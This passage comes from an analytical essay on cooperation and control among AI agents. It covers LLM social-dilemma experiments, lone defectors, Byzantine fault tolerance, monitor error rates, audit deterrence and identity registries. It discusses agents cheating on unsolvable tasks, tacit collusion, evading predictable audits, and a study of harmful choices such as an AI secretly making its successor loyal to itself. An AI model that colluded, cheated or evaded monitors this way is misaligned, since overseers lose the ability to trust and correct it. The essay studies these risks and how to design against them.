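Huang and colleagues conclude that most current models are not prosocial unless told to be. Using the games without contracts, goals or hidden effort, they estimated the value of λ that best explained each model's choices, allowing for some randomness. The estimate was 0.11 for GPT-5.4 and zero for GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemma and Grok. All four were indistinguishable from a purely selfish player, and GPT-5.4 Mini was, if anything, more competitive than a selfish player would be. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model and the only one that does not reason before answering, was clearly prosocial, with an estimate of at least 4.1.

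On this basis, Huang and colleagues expect that the other four models would not close the cooperation gap on their own. Yet when these models had an enforced contract and no goal, they reached the best total in 80 to 96 percent of games with hidden effort. Mutual high effort is not an equilibrium in those games when λ is zero, and in the software example it becomes one only when λ is above 2.

The estimates therefore describe how the models play a single round with a stranger when they have made no agreement. They are a poor guide to how the same models act once they have made one.

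### Fishing under a contract

The other experiment was a fishing simulation much like Rehm's. Five agents shared a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever they left each month doubled, up to that capacity. If each agent caught ten tons a month, the lake would refill every month and the group would catch 600 tons over a year. In another version, the fish population grew by a factor that varied unpredictably, so no fixed catch limit could be right every month. The agents could discuss contracts and adopt them by majority vote, and Huang and colleagues varied how many of the five were prosocial.

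Averaged over all contract conditions, replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons and made the fishery last about four months longer. Unenforced contracts added about 30 tons. Enforced contracts added nothing, and they lowered the catch by about 28 tons when the fish doubled reliably.

That last result isn't evidence for the theorem, because when the fish doubled reliably, the agents could have written the ideal rule in one sentence. Instead, they often set limits that were far too strict. One group of GPT-4o agents allowed each member 1.5 tons a month while the lake held less than 75. At 74 tons, the five agents could have caught 24 tons and the lake would still have been full a month later, but their contract allowed only 7.5. Groups with wasteful contracts renegotiated them in only 12.2 percent of the rounds in which they could have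 done better. Good intentions don't prevent this kind of mistake. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a similar simulation in which altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved.

Selfish agents tried to overfish in 28.2 percent of rounds under enforced contracts and 38.7 percent under unenforced ones. The enforcement program only cut an excessive catch down to the limit, so they had little to lose by trying. Their attempts show that enforcement had not changed these agents' goals. They would presumably have taken more fish wherever the program allowed it, just as the selfish players in the prisoner's dilemma saved effort.

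Whether agents expect enforcement also matters. In a small additional test, Huang and colleagues gave Grok the same contract and changed only whether they told it the contract would be enforced. In the one-round games, Grok broke the contract 4 percent of the time when it expected enforcement and 27 percent when it did not. In the fishery, which had a very strict limit of 3 tons each, the figures were 51 and 85 percent.

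The prosocial agents in the fishery may not have been knights in the usual sense. Huang and colleagues told each one that if it caught 10 fish and the others caught 40, "you get 50 as reward". A knave who believed this would also protect the lake, because the group's catch would be its own reward. The experiment shows how well agents do when each pursues the group's total, whether out of concern for the others or for its own reward.

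### One knave among knights

Huang and colleagues concede that even one selfish agent can make the fishery collapse and gain more than the others while doing so. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) tested a lone defector in the simulation this fishery was based on. They put four agents in charge of a shared resource and made one uncooperative. A separate program planned that agent's moves and revised the plan every round, choosing plans that would be profitable, persuasive and hard to detect.

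| Model | Runs in which the resource lasted 12 rounds, all cooperative | The same, with one uncooperative agent | Average rounds survived with one uncooperative agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 0% | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 0% | 3.5 |

These figures average over six kinds of bad behavior. Some, such as punishing others even when it hurts the punisher, are closer to an adversary's behavior than to a knave's. Greedy agents and those that rushed to take the most first caused the fastest collapses, while agents that misled others about their intentions took longer to ruin the resource.

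A patient knave wouldn't necessarily empty the lake in Huang and colleagues' fishery. If four knights each take 10 tons a month, a knave could take the other 60 tons in the first month, but it would get 120 tons by taking 10 a month for a year. The knave would gain more by emptying the lake if it could then move on to another one. An AI agent that can leave a marketplace and enter a new one is in this position. An agent that looks only one month ahead will also empty the lake, even if it has no other to move to.

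The number of knaves can also grow. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for social dilemmas, some with a selfish aim and some with a collective one. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and aim of users who earned more. In large groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and the groups did badly. One reason is that a player who contributes a token in their public goods game loses half a token overall in a group of four, but 0.97 in a group of 64.

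These users had no contracts or other rules to protect the cooperative strategies. In *CoopEval*, copying the most successful models had the opposite effect once there were contracts or mediators. Emanuel Tewolde, who led that work, gives this as a reason to start with the rules. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, he accepts that prosocial prompts and training can help, but objects that an open system "cannot assume that every participant receives the same moral instruction". He also doubts that an instruction to sacrifice one's own payoff would survive strong pressure to perform.

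Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's code for signs of prosociality before agreeing to work together. This would require operators to reveal what they usually keep private, and the prompt an operator shows a partner may not be the one its agent is using.

Hume would have had the same objection to a design that relies on knights, since it leaves everyone depending on the goodwill of whichever agents take part. Even a high proportion of knights gives little security when one knave can ruin a group. If 95 percent of agents are knights and groups form at random, the chance that a group contains no knave is 77 percent for a group of five but only 8 percent for a group of 50.

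How much this matters depends on how much harm a single knave can do. In the software example without a rule, a knight that works carefully loses 6 points if its partner is a knave, while the knave earns 18. Under the fine for non-delivery, the knight earns 9 and the knave 14. The fine cannot make the knave careful, but a knight that mistakenly trusts a knave does much better with the fine than without it.

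## What does it cost to treat cooperative AI agents as adversaries?

A fine for failing to deliver costs a reliable agent almost nothing, because it never has to pay. But a designer who fears adversaries can't rely on fines, and has to check agents' work, duplicate it, forbid acts that could do damage and expel suspects. If most agents are cooperative, most of the burden of these measures falls on them and the people they serve.

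### Checking

Operators use agents so that they don't have to do the work or even follow it. The economics blog Knowledge Problem describes a household agent that buys electricity and charges the family's car overnight, and observes that constant oversight "defeats the point of delegation". If a task takes a person 30 minutes and checking an agent's version takes 10, checking every task cuts the time saved per task from 30 minutes to 20. If the work is so hard to judge that checking takes 30 minutes, the agent saves no time.

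Checking knaves takes much less time than checking adversaries. If a knave caught cheating loses more than ten times what it gains by cheating, the designer need only check one task in ten, which takes an average of one minute per task across all tasks. An adversary may not care about the penalty, so spot checks would miss nine in ten of its harmful acts. To stop them all, the designer has to check every task, which takes ten times as long.

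Other AI agents could do the checking, but this would still require resources. In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, Ray (2025) models a supervising agent that learns more about the workers the more resources it spends. The supervisor is self-interested too, so the designer has to reward it for monitoring carefully. Ray also finds it efficient to match the best supervisors with the best workers, which means the most capable agents would also be the most expensive to check. These results are theoretical and assume that agents respond to rewards and penalties, which real AI agents may not do.

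### Redundancy

A designer can also have several machines do the same job, so that no single one can ruin it. Liskov's *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* describes two protocols for keeping identical copies of a service on several machines. One survives crashes, in which a machine stops. The other survives Byzantine failures, in which a machine is treated as an adversary that may do anything, including telling different machines different things. Tolerating *f* crashes normally takes 2*f* + 1 machines, while tolerating *f* Byzantine failures takes 3*f* + 1.

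Suppose a marketplace has three machines that record sales, and any two of them can confirm a sale. It can't wait for all three, because one may have stopped. Any two pairs share at least one machine. If machines can only stop, the shared machine has a record that Ann bought an item and won't confirm a sale of the same item to Ben. If the shared machine is an adversary, it can confirm Ann's purchase with one partner and Ben's with the other. Adding a fourth machine and requiring three to confirm each sale prevents this. Any two groups of three share at least two machines, and at most one of those is an adversary, so an honest machine will block the double sale.

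In general, a system of *n* machines must be able to act on *n* − *f* answers, and two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* machines. If machines can only stop, one shared machine is enough, so

*n* − 2*f* ≥ 1, or *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1.

If *f* machines may be adversaries, the overlap must contain at least *f* + 1, so

*n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, or *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

*Odontoceti* (2025), a paper on a blockchain protocol, uses the same overlap to prove that two conflicting decisions cannot both pass.

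Protecting against ten failures therefore takes 21 machines if the failed machines can only stop and 31 if they can do anything. A designer who can limit how many of the ten will be adversaries needs fewer than 31. *A PoW-less Bitcoin with Certified Byzantine Consensus* (2022) gives a formula for a mixture: three machines for each Byzantine failure, two for each crash, and one more. Two adversaries and eight crashes therefore require 23 machines, eight fewer than treating all ten as adversaries.

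The extra machines are not always necessary. The protocol in *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (Abraham, Devadas and colleagues, 2017) needs only 2*f* + 1 machines even against adversaries, provided that machines sign their messages and the messages arrive within a known time. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) shows that, without that time limit, a system can work with fewer than 3*f* + 1 machines only if at least 2*f* + 1 of them have a component that cannot behave arbitrarily. A designer might therefore pay for trusted hardware instead of more machines.

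### Separating the selfish from the malicious

These formulas have no separate category for knaves. A selfish machine that breaks the rules to save effort counts as Byzantine, even if it would have obeyed a better set of rules. Suppose that of 100 machines, 5 are broken or malicious and 60 are selfish. If all 65 counted as adversaries, the system would need 196 machines. Adding machines in the same proportions would not help, because 65% would still count as faulty and the share must be below a third.

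Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, solved this problem for a service in which people's computers store one another's backups. They distinguish three kinds of machine:

- **Altruistic** machines follow the rules even when breaking them would pay.
- **Rational** machines break the rules only when they gain by it.
- **Byzantine** machines may do anything.

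Only Byzantine machines count towards *f*, and the service needs 3*f* + 2 machines, so a hundred machines can tolerate up to 32 adversaries even if all the others are selfish. The additional machine is needed because the protocol keeps whichever machine proposes the next entry in the shared record out of the later steps. That machine has a conflict of interest, since it benefits if its own proposal succeeds.

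The service makes obedience the best choice for selfish machines. If a machine fails to send an expected message, the others stop dealing with it until it does. A machine might send a short message claiming that a command never arrived instead of a long one repeating the command, so the protocol pads the short message to the length of the longest possible command. Machines sign receipts for the files they store. If one deletes a file too early, the receipt is evidence against it, and the others expel it.

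This protection slowed the system down. Five machines took just under 60 milliseconds to agree on an entry, compared with 15 milliseconds, on less powerful hardware, for the protocol in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999). Aiyer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the digital signatures their protocol needs, and partly to the programming language they used.

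Other parts of the service added little overhead. An audit of up to 40 gigabytes of stored data required 38 megabytes of traffic, or about 0.1 percent, because machines compared lists of what they had stored instead of the files. Aiyer and colleagues also let machines deal with each other directly and call in the group only if one didn't respond. The threat of calling in the group was enough to make selfish machines respond. For a 2-megabyte file, dealing directly cut storage time by 40 percent and traffic by a factor of five compared with sending everything through the group.

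The model would save less if AI agents colluded. Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational machines act separately, and count any that collude as Byzantine. In Pierucci and colleagues' simulated market, pairs of selfish agents learned to collude without talking, so a designer might have to count many knaves as adversaries. The backup service also relies on a trusted authority to control who joins, and its designers knew what would benefit a selfish machine. An open marketplace for AI agents may have neither such an authority nor that knowledge.

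Altruistic machines can lose out under such rules even when nobody mistakes them for adversaries. Martin (2007), in *Leveraging Altruism in Cooperative Services*, objects that the earlier protocols made altruistic machines behave exactly like selfish ones, and so wasted what the altruistic machines would have added. In his example, machines can report whether they are busy. Nobody can verify the reports, and a selfish machine will always claim to be busy to avoid work, so a designer who trusts nobody would ignore them. But if a job costs a busy machine 10 units and an idle one 1, as in Martin's model, moving a job from a busy machine to an honest idle one saves 9 units.

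### When copies fail together

All of these calculations assume that at most *f* machines fail. In theory, four copies of an AI model can tolerate one adversary, but a message that deceives one copy may deceive all four. Using separately built systems only partly helps. A 2020 blog review of Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, published under the same title, warns that developers who write separate versions of a program tend to make similar mistakes. The warning was about ordinary software, but AI models from different companies may also share faults.

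If models do fail independently, the formula applies to models as well as machines. A panel of 31 agents can tolerate ten adversaries. If the panel is divided as evenly as possible among three models, one model runs on 11 agents, so a fault in that model alone exceeds the limit. With four models divided as evenly, none runs on more than eight agents, and the panel can survive the failure of any one model.

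### Useful acts forbidden

Banning a risky action also stops the agents that would have used it for good purposes. In a marketplace, for example, a buyer's agent may want to change the delivery address after paying. This helps a customer who has moved house, but a thief can use it to steal the goods.

Suppose agents request 1,000 address changes a day. Two are fraudulent and cost $400 each, while each of the other 998 is worth $5 to the customer. Banning address changes would prevent $800 of fraud but cost customers $4,990. A ban would be worthwhile only if more than about 1.2 percent of requests were fraudulent. If asking customers to confirm each change stopped the fraud and cost 50 cents per request, the marketplace would spend $500 to prevent the same $800 loss.

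The most valuable acts may be rare ones that the designer didn't foresee. A rule against contacting anyone outside the task could stop an agent from deceiving a stranger, but also from warning one. How much this matters depends on how often agents would give a warning. In the Hugging Face incident, hardly any agents considered alerting a person, so such a rule would have prevented very few warnings.

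### False accusations

Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 agents, of which 1 percent are knaves. Its monitor catches 95 percent of the knaves and wrongly flags 2 percent of the knights. Even with these low error rates, about two thirds of the agents it flags are knights.

| | Knaves | Knights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in the marketplace | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Agents flagged | 95 | 198 | 293 |
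| Share of those flagged | 32% | 68% | 100% |

The monitor is far less likely to flag any one knight than any one knave, but there are 99 times as many knights. If *k* is the share of knaves, *a* the share of knaves that the monitor catches and *b* the share of knights that it wrongly flags, then the share of knights among the flagged agents is

(1 − *k*) × *b* / (*k* × *a* + (1 − *k*) × *b*).

Catching more knaves barely changes the share of flagged agents that are knights. Even if the monitor caught every knave, that share would be 66 percent. Reducing the proportion of knights flagged from 2 percent to 0.2 percent would lower it to 17 percent. The share also depends on how common knaves are. If 10 percent of agents were knaves, the original monitor's flags would be right 84 percent of the time.

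Repeated checks make false accusations more common. If the monitor checked every agent daily and its errors were independent from day to day, it would flag about 45 percent of the knights at least once in 30 days. In practice, it would probably repeat the same mistakes, so it would flag fewer knights but might flag those doing unusual work again and again.

Adversaries can also make false accusations. In the backup service, if one machine claims that another never replied, nobody else can tell which of them is at fault. Aiyer and colleagues therefore have the group condemn a machine for silence only after at least *f* + 1 different machines report it. There are at most *f* adversaries, so they can't get an honest machine expelled by lying. Signed receipts protect honest machines better, because an honest machine never signs a contradiction that others could use against it. Much of the work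 AI agents do leaves no such proof, so a marketplace may have to act on suspicion.

### When does control pay?

Control pays when the harm it prevents among knaves exceeds its running cost for all agents plus the value lost among knights. If *H* is the harm prevented per knave, *C* the running cost per agent and *L* the loss per knight, this means

*k* × *H* > *C* + (1 − *k*) × *L*.

Suppose that each knave in the marketplace would do $500 of harm and that the monitor costs $2 per agent. The marketplace expels every agent the monitor flags, losing $300 worth of business for each knight. Its rules also block useful acts worth $1 per knight. *H* is 95 percent of $500, or $475, and *L* is $7, made up of $6 for the risk of wrongful expulsion and $1 for the blocked acts. Control is worthwhile if the share of knaves is greater than

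(*C* + *L*) / (*H* + *L*) = 9 / 482 ≈ 1.9%.

Only 1 percent of the agents are knaves, so the marketplace would do better without this control. Now suppose it pays $20 to have each flagged agent reviewed before expelling it. The review is as accurate as the monitor, and its mistakes are independent of the monitor's. It clears about 194 of the 198 flagged knights and five of the 95 flagged knaves.

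| | Expel every flagged agent | Review flagged agents first |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $47,500 | $45,000 |
| Cost of monitoring and review | $20,000 | $25,860 |
| Loss from expelled knights | $59,400 | $1,200 |
| Useful acts blocked | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Net result | −$41,800 | +$8,040 |

The review makes control worthwhile, although control then catches slightly fewer knaves. But the review has to make different mistakes from the monitor. A copy of the monitor that looked at the same evidence might confirm the monitor's errors, and the marketplace would pay for the review without saving any knights.

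The table's figures depend on knights staying as cooperative as before. There are so many knights that if control made each one contribute just $1 less, total contributions would fall by $9,900, and the rule's $8,040 gain would become a $1,860 loss.

### Does distrust make AI agents less cooperative?

Falk and Kosfeld found this effect in people, but it needs a separate test in AI agents. Enforcement may have had a similar effect in Huang and colleagues' stag hunt, though bad drafting could also explain that result. How a rule is described might matter as much as the rule itself. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, o1-mini seemed to free-ride less when the researchers called the game a community project, so a prompt that calls agents suspects might make them free-ride more.

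A direct test could copy the Mechanical Turk photograph experiment. Researchers would give the same agents a task with and without a limit that covers only part of the work, then measure the quality of the work it doesn't cover. Some prompts would describe the limit as routine and others as a response to suspected cheating. A third set would contain an equally long instruction unrelated to control, because extra text may itself distract a model. If quality fell only under the prompts that mentioned suspected cheating, distrust would be the likely cause.

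Distrust could also reach AI agents through their training text. If people write mostly about AI systems that lie and seize power, a model might learn to behave that way when it plays the part of an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several versions of a small language model. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. For one version, these documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and for the other, they showed AI systems behaving well.

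Tice and colleagues then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with one acceptable and one harmful choice. In one, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values instead of the developers'. Some scenarios matched situations in the artificial documents, while others came from textbooks that the documents did not cover. The table shows how often each model made the harmful choice before it was trained as an assistant.

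| Training text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about bad AI slightly increased harmful choices, but not in the textbook scenarios. After the models were all given the same training to become assistants, the one trained on these documents throughout made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. But the increase lasted in some models that were given the documents only late in training.

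The evidence that good examples help is much stronger. After both models were trained as assistants and prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training included text about well-behaved AI made the harmful choice 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Many of the good examples described an AI that considered a harmful act and rejected it, so mentioning that agents might misbehave need not do damage.

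This experiment tested how models were affected by what they had read, not by how anyone treated them, so it doesn't show what happens when somebody controls an AI agent. None of the scenarios required the models to give up anything for another agent. The models were also far smaller than current ones, and Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the training to see how much the results varied by chance. A designer has little reason to fear that one strict set of rules will make future models behave badly, but some reason to want those models' training text to include agents that behave well.

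If distrust did make knights less willing to cooperate, we could lose more than their own contributions. Wong and Alvisi, in *It's on Me! The Benefit of Altruism in BAR Environments*, study two computers interacting for the last time. One holds data the other needs but has nothing to gain by sending it. The other can pester it with repeated requests, which burden both computers.

If every computer is either selfish or an adversary, a selfish one won't pester, because it expects no reply. Without the threat of pestering, selfish computers have no reason to send the data. A few altruists make pestering worth trying, so selfish computers send the data to avoid it. In Wong and Alvisi's simulations, this could work with fewer than 10 percent altruists, even when the network lost 5 percent of messages and more than half of the other computers were adversaries.

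More generosity would not necessarily help. When altruists sent data whenever anyone pestered them, selfish computers sometimes stopped cooperating, and it took an implausibly large share of altruists to get them to cooperate. This result applies to a particular kind of exchange, but it is a reason not to measure a knight's value only by the work it does itself.

### One very large harm

So far, every knave in the marketplace has done the same modest amount of harm. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of the agents is an adversary able to cause $100 million of damage, and that the monitor would catch it 95 percent of the time. Expelling every flagged agent would then prevent an additional $95,000 of expected harm, turning the marketplace's $41,800 loss from this policy into an expected gain of $53,200.

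A designer would probably not see this gain in practice, because in 999 cases out of 1,000 there is no such adversary and the marketplace loses $41,800. A designer who judged the rule by its usual results would scrap it. The average harm per agent in an ordinary sample is therefore a poor guide when most of the expected loss comes from an event the sample is unlikely to contain.

But the calculation depends on the probability of such an adversary, which may be impossible to measure. The rule breaks even if that probability is about 1 in 2,300. If it were 1 in 10,000, the marketplace would again face an expected loss, in this case $32,300. A designer could justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough disaster. This includes opposite rules, since strict control may create disasters of its own, as in Vermeule's example of the standing army.

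The control also has to work against the adversary it is meant to stop. An agent capable of such damage may be better at hiding than an ordinary knave. If the monitor caught it only 10 percent of the time, the expected benefit would fall from $95,000 to $10,000, and the rule would lose money again. A large possible harm is a good reason to use controls that would probably prevent it, but not to use monitoring that mostly catches small cheats and innocent agents.

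### Do good agents lose much by accepting checks?

A defender of strict control can argue that good agents should accept it for as long as nobody can verify their values. A good agent loses a little time or an occasional opportunity to a check, but the check may prevent serious harm if the agent only appears good, perhaps because of a training fault it can't detect itself. The agent's own confidence doesn't prove that its values are good, since a faulty agent might be just as confident.

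This argument should appeal to knights in particular. A knight that can't prove it is one knows that knaves will make the same claims, and it cares about the people those knaves would hurt. If it weighs others' losses the same as its own, it will accept any control that passes the break-even rule, even one that leaves it worse off, whereas a knave would accept only if it gained something by doing so.

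However, the same reasoning leads the knight to reject controls that fail the rule. A log of their actions may do good agents little harm, while a ban on most useful work may do them a great deal, so each control needs its own calculation. Averages can also hide how unevenly the losses fall. In the marketplace without a review, the risk of expulsion costs an average of $6 per knight, but the loss is $300 for each of the 198 knights expelled and nothing for the rest. An expelled agent may lose nothing that matters to it, but its operator loses a business and its customers lose a service they relied on.

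The argument also holds only while nobody can verify the agents' values. If developers and marketplaces never get better at verifying them, a temporary precaution becomes permanent. An agent's willingness to be checked can't prove that its values are good, because a knave can fake willingness as easily as it can fake its way through an entry test. The agent's behavior when it has no sign that anyone is checking would be better evidence.

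Finally, the argument assumes that whoever does the checking has good intentions. Developers might train agents to accept checks without resentment, which would avoid one of the problems that arise when people feel distrusted. But an agent trained to submit to any controller would also submit to a marketplace that expelled its rivals' agents on false charges. A good agent has reason to accept a check that other people can inspect and that it can dispute through an open procedure, but much less reason to accept one that only protects the power of whoever imposed it.

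## What would rules that suit both kinds of AI agent look like?

A designer can restrain knaves without burdening everyone else by writing the ordinary rules for agents that would mostly comply anyway. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who gave Le Grand the idea behind his devoted doctor, argued for this approach in 1996. Tena-Sánchez (2011) explains Pettit's distinction between deviant-centred and complier-centred rules in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design which Promote Compliance*. A deviant-centred designer looks for a reward or penalty large enough to make the most selfish member of a group comply, then applies it to the whole group. A complier-centred designer starts with the members who are willing to cooperate and makes separate arrangements for the rest.

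Some of Pettit's objections to deviant-centred rules are forms of crowding out, but two might apply even to an AI agent that feels no resentment. A heavy penalty suggests that other people are breaking the rule, which weakens the case for keeping it. It also draws attention to ways of breaking it. In Pettit's example, a worker who has to watch the clock because lateness carries a heavy penalty starts to notice when he could get away with being late. An AI agent reads its rules as text, so a long list of forbidden tricks might teach it some it would never have tried. Researchers could test this by giving some agents the list and others a one-line rule.

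### Screening, then penalties in reserve

Pettit would screen people and options before using any penalty. For example, the parties to a court case can object to a juror who has an interest in the outcome. They can do this without accusing the juror of anything, and the court then doesn't have to watch him.

Screening AI agents is difficult because a knave can behave well in an entry test. It is easier to screen their options. If an agent's payment card works only at approved shops, the agent can't spend the money elsewhere, whatever its motives. Designers can also add options. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were stuck on tasks that had no solution. Some might have had less reason to cheat if they had been able to report this without losing marks.

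After screening, Pettit would use mild rewards and penalties that don't imply that people are wicked. He would reserve heavy penalties for people who keep breaking the rules.

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, arrange these penalties in an "enforcement pyramid". A regulator first tries to persuade a firm to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a fine, prosecutes, suspends the firm's licence and finally revokes it. It returns to persuasion once the firm complies. The intermediate steps matter because a regulator that can only revoke licences will seldom dare to do so, and firms know this. A marketplace that can only expel agents would have the same difficulty with an agent that brings in large fees.

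Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked on price controls in the United States during the Second World War. He thought 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would obey if the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible. The heavy penalties therefore also reassure firms that are willing to comply but don't want to be at a disadvantage. Bowles based his estimate on experience, and nobody has made a similar one for AI agents.

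Much of the evidence for the pyramid comes from Braithwaite's interviews and observations in nursing homes, mines and pharmaceutical companies. Inspectors who acted like tough enforcers learned little, while friendly inspectors got tips from staff and could later use them to enforce the rules. This research shows that businesspeople have mixed motives, but it doesn't measure how much better firms comply under a pyramid than under other systems.

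The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found a similar pattern in communities that had successfully shared forests, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations. In her chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009), she recalls being puzzled that the first penalty was often too small to make breaking the rules unprofitable. She concluded that it served mainly to show the offender that others had noticed, and to show everyone else that the rule still held. That reassurance matters to people who cooperate only as long as others do. Penalties became harsher if the offences continued or were serious.

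Graduated sanctions are one of eight principles Ostrom drew from comparing lasting arrangements with failed ones. Of 33 later papers that assessed the principles, 24 supported them moderately or strongly. But that count reflects each paper's overall verdict, so it doesn't show how well graduated sanctions did on their own. The people in the communities studied could also recognise one another.

The table applies these ideas to a marketplace for AI agents.

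| Step | Knight | Knave | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the rule and ask for a correction | Corrects an honest mistake | May keep cheating to see what happens | Gains time |
| Record a warning | Learns that others noticed | Learns that it can be caught | Gains more time |
| Charge a small fine and audit more often | Loses little if the finding was wrong | Finds cheating less profitable | Pays and carries on |
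| Suspend | Seldom gets this far | Loses more than it gained | Has to stop for a while |
| Expel | Almost never gets this far | Complies earlier to avoid this | Has to stop, unless it can return under another name |

### An audit that leaves most acts alone

Suppose an agent gains 10 by misreporting a delivery. The marketplace audits 5 percent of deliveries at random, and a proven cheat must give back the 10 and lose a further 200. A knave that cheats can expect

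0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −0.5,

so it does slightly better by being honest. If it could keep the 10 when caught, the expected result would be exactly zero and the audit would not quite deter it. A knight would have reported honestly anyway, and the marketplace leaves 95 percent of its deliveries unchecked.

In general, if cheating gains *G* and a proven cheat loses *S* on top of returning the gain, cheating doesn't pay when the audit rate is above

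*G* / (*G* + *S*).

The required rate rises quickly as the loss shrinks:

| Further loss to a proven cheat | Audit rate needed to deter a gain of 10 |
|---|---|
| 200 | Above 4.8% |
| 50 | Above 16.7% |
| 10 | Above 50% |
| 0 | No rate is enough |

If an operator can replace a banned account for 50, the marketplace has to audit more than three times as many deliveries. If a banned agent can return as a new copy for free, even auditing every delivery only takes back what the agent gained. No loss will deter an agent that ignores losses.

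Audits also fail if agents can predict them. If the marketplace checks every twentieth delivery, a knave can report that one honestly, cheat on the other 19 and gain 190. Checking deliveries that resemble past cheating can fail too, because cheats can change their habits. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue more generally that the harder a system exploits a pattern in others' behavior, the sooner they adapt and make the pattern useless. The marketplace can make its audits harder to predict by picking some deliveries to check at random, after the agents have reported them.

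A penalty of 200 for a first offence conflicts with Ostrom's principle that the first sanction should be small. Suppose the first proven offence brings only a warning and the return of the 10. A knave will then cheat until it is warned. At an audit rate of 5 percent, this takes 20 attempts on average, of which 19 succeed, so the knave gains 190 before the threat of losing 200 for a second offence makes it stop. In a marketplace with 100 knaves and 9,900 knights, the victims lose an average of 19,000 in total.

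But the warning also protects knights who break a rule by accident. If the penalty is a suspension that costs an agent 200 in lost business, the warning is worth having as long as it spares more than 95 knights, or about 1 percent of them. This calculation assumes that each operator gets only one warning. If every new copy of an agent starts with a clean record, a knavish operator can gain another 190 with each copy. Both the audit and the warning therefore depend on the marketplace being able to identify each agent's operator.

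### Tying an agent to its operator

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose "identity binding", which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare this to a car's number plate, which lets the authorities find the driver without displaying the driver's name. Identity binding would also make it harder for one person to pose as many. They describe a man who defrauded the music service Spotify of more than $10 million by generating songs automatically and using fake accounts to play them.

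Participants in an August 2026 workshop designed a more detailed system (Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026). An operator would register an agent with an independent registry and receive an identifier that didn't reveal the operator's name. A separate profile could list the models the agent used, how they had performed in tests and what the operator had authorised the agent to do. Anyone dealing with the agent could ignore the identifier, check that it existed or ask for parts of the profile. If the agent caused harm, a legal process could make the registry disclose who was responsible. The system would also have to track agents that split into several versions or merge with others.

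The three conditions taken from Le Grand's objections to performance pay can be used to test this proposal. One is that a knave must gain by complying. An identifier can make a ban or a debt follow the operator from one copy to the next, though it doesn't itself punish anybody. In the audit example, this would restore the loss to 200. But a knave still needs a reason to register. The workshop's design lets each party decide whether to check for an identifier, so if most don't, a knave can do without one.

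Knights would probably remain willing, since everyone seeking the same kind of access would face the same request. But registration has drawbacks even for honest operators. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and that thieves could steal the stored identities.

Some loopholes would remain. An operator could register through a company with no assets, so the identifier would lead to somebody who couldn't pay. The workshop called its identifiers "pairwise", which usually means that each party sees a different one. If so, two victims of the same cheat couldn't find that out by comparing identifiers, and the registry would have to tell them. Linking the records would allow victims to share information about reputations but reduce privacy, so the registry would have to decide how many complaints justified it.

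Hadfield and colleagues also suggest that AI companies regularly publish figures on how their models behave in use, including how often agents cheat or try to collude. These figures would help a designer estimate how common knaves are, although the companies would be reporting on themselves. None of these proposals comes with evidence from a working marketplace.

### Earning the right to publish

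Törnberg has built MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents that do research. Agents can write papers much faster than anyone can review them, and a knave would submit many and review none. The journal therefore rewards agents for contributing. An operator's agents earn credits by writing adequate reviews or making editorial decisions, and they spend credits when they submit papers.

Suppose each paper needs three reviews, a submission requires three credits and a review earns one. An operator who submits 100 papers must then supply 300 reviews, so the journal never runs short of reviewers. A knave complies because it wants to publish. A knight that would have reviewed papers anyway loses nothing, though it might come to see reviewing as a way to earn credits and stop when it has enough, much as the parents in Haifa treated the fine as a price.

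The largest loophole is careless reviewing. If a careful review takes an agent 10 units of computing power and a careless one takes 1, a knave saves 9 by being careless. Törnberg suggests having others review the reviews. If they check 5 percent and always recognise carelessness, the penalty for a careless review has to be worth more than 180 units, the computing power needed for 18 careful reviews. But a careless review that finds no errors can look like a careful review of a sound paper. If the checkers recognise carelessness only half the time, the penalty has to be twice as large. Since no check will catch everything, the journal still benefits from reviewers who do more than the credits require.

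The credit system follows from one of seven principles that Törnberg proposes for institutions of AI agents:

- **Reciprocal contributions:** Agents that use a shared resource should help to provide it.
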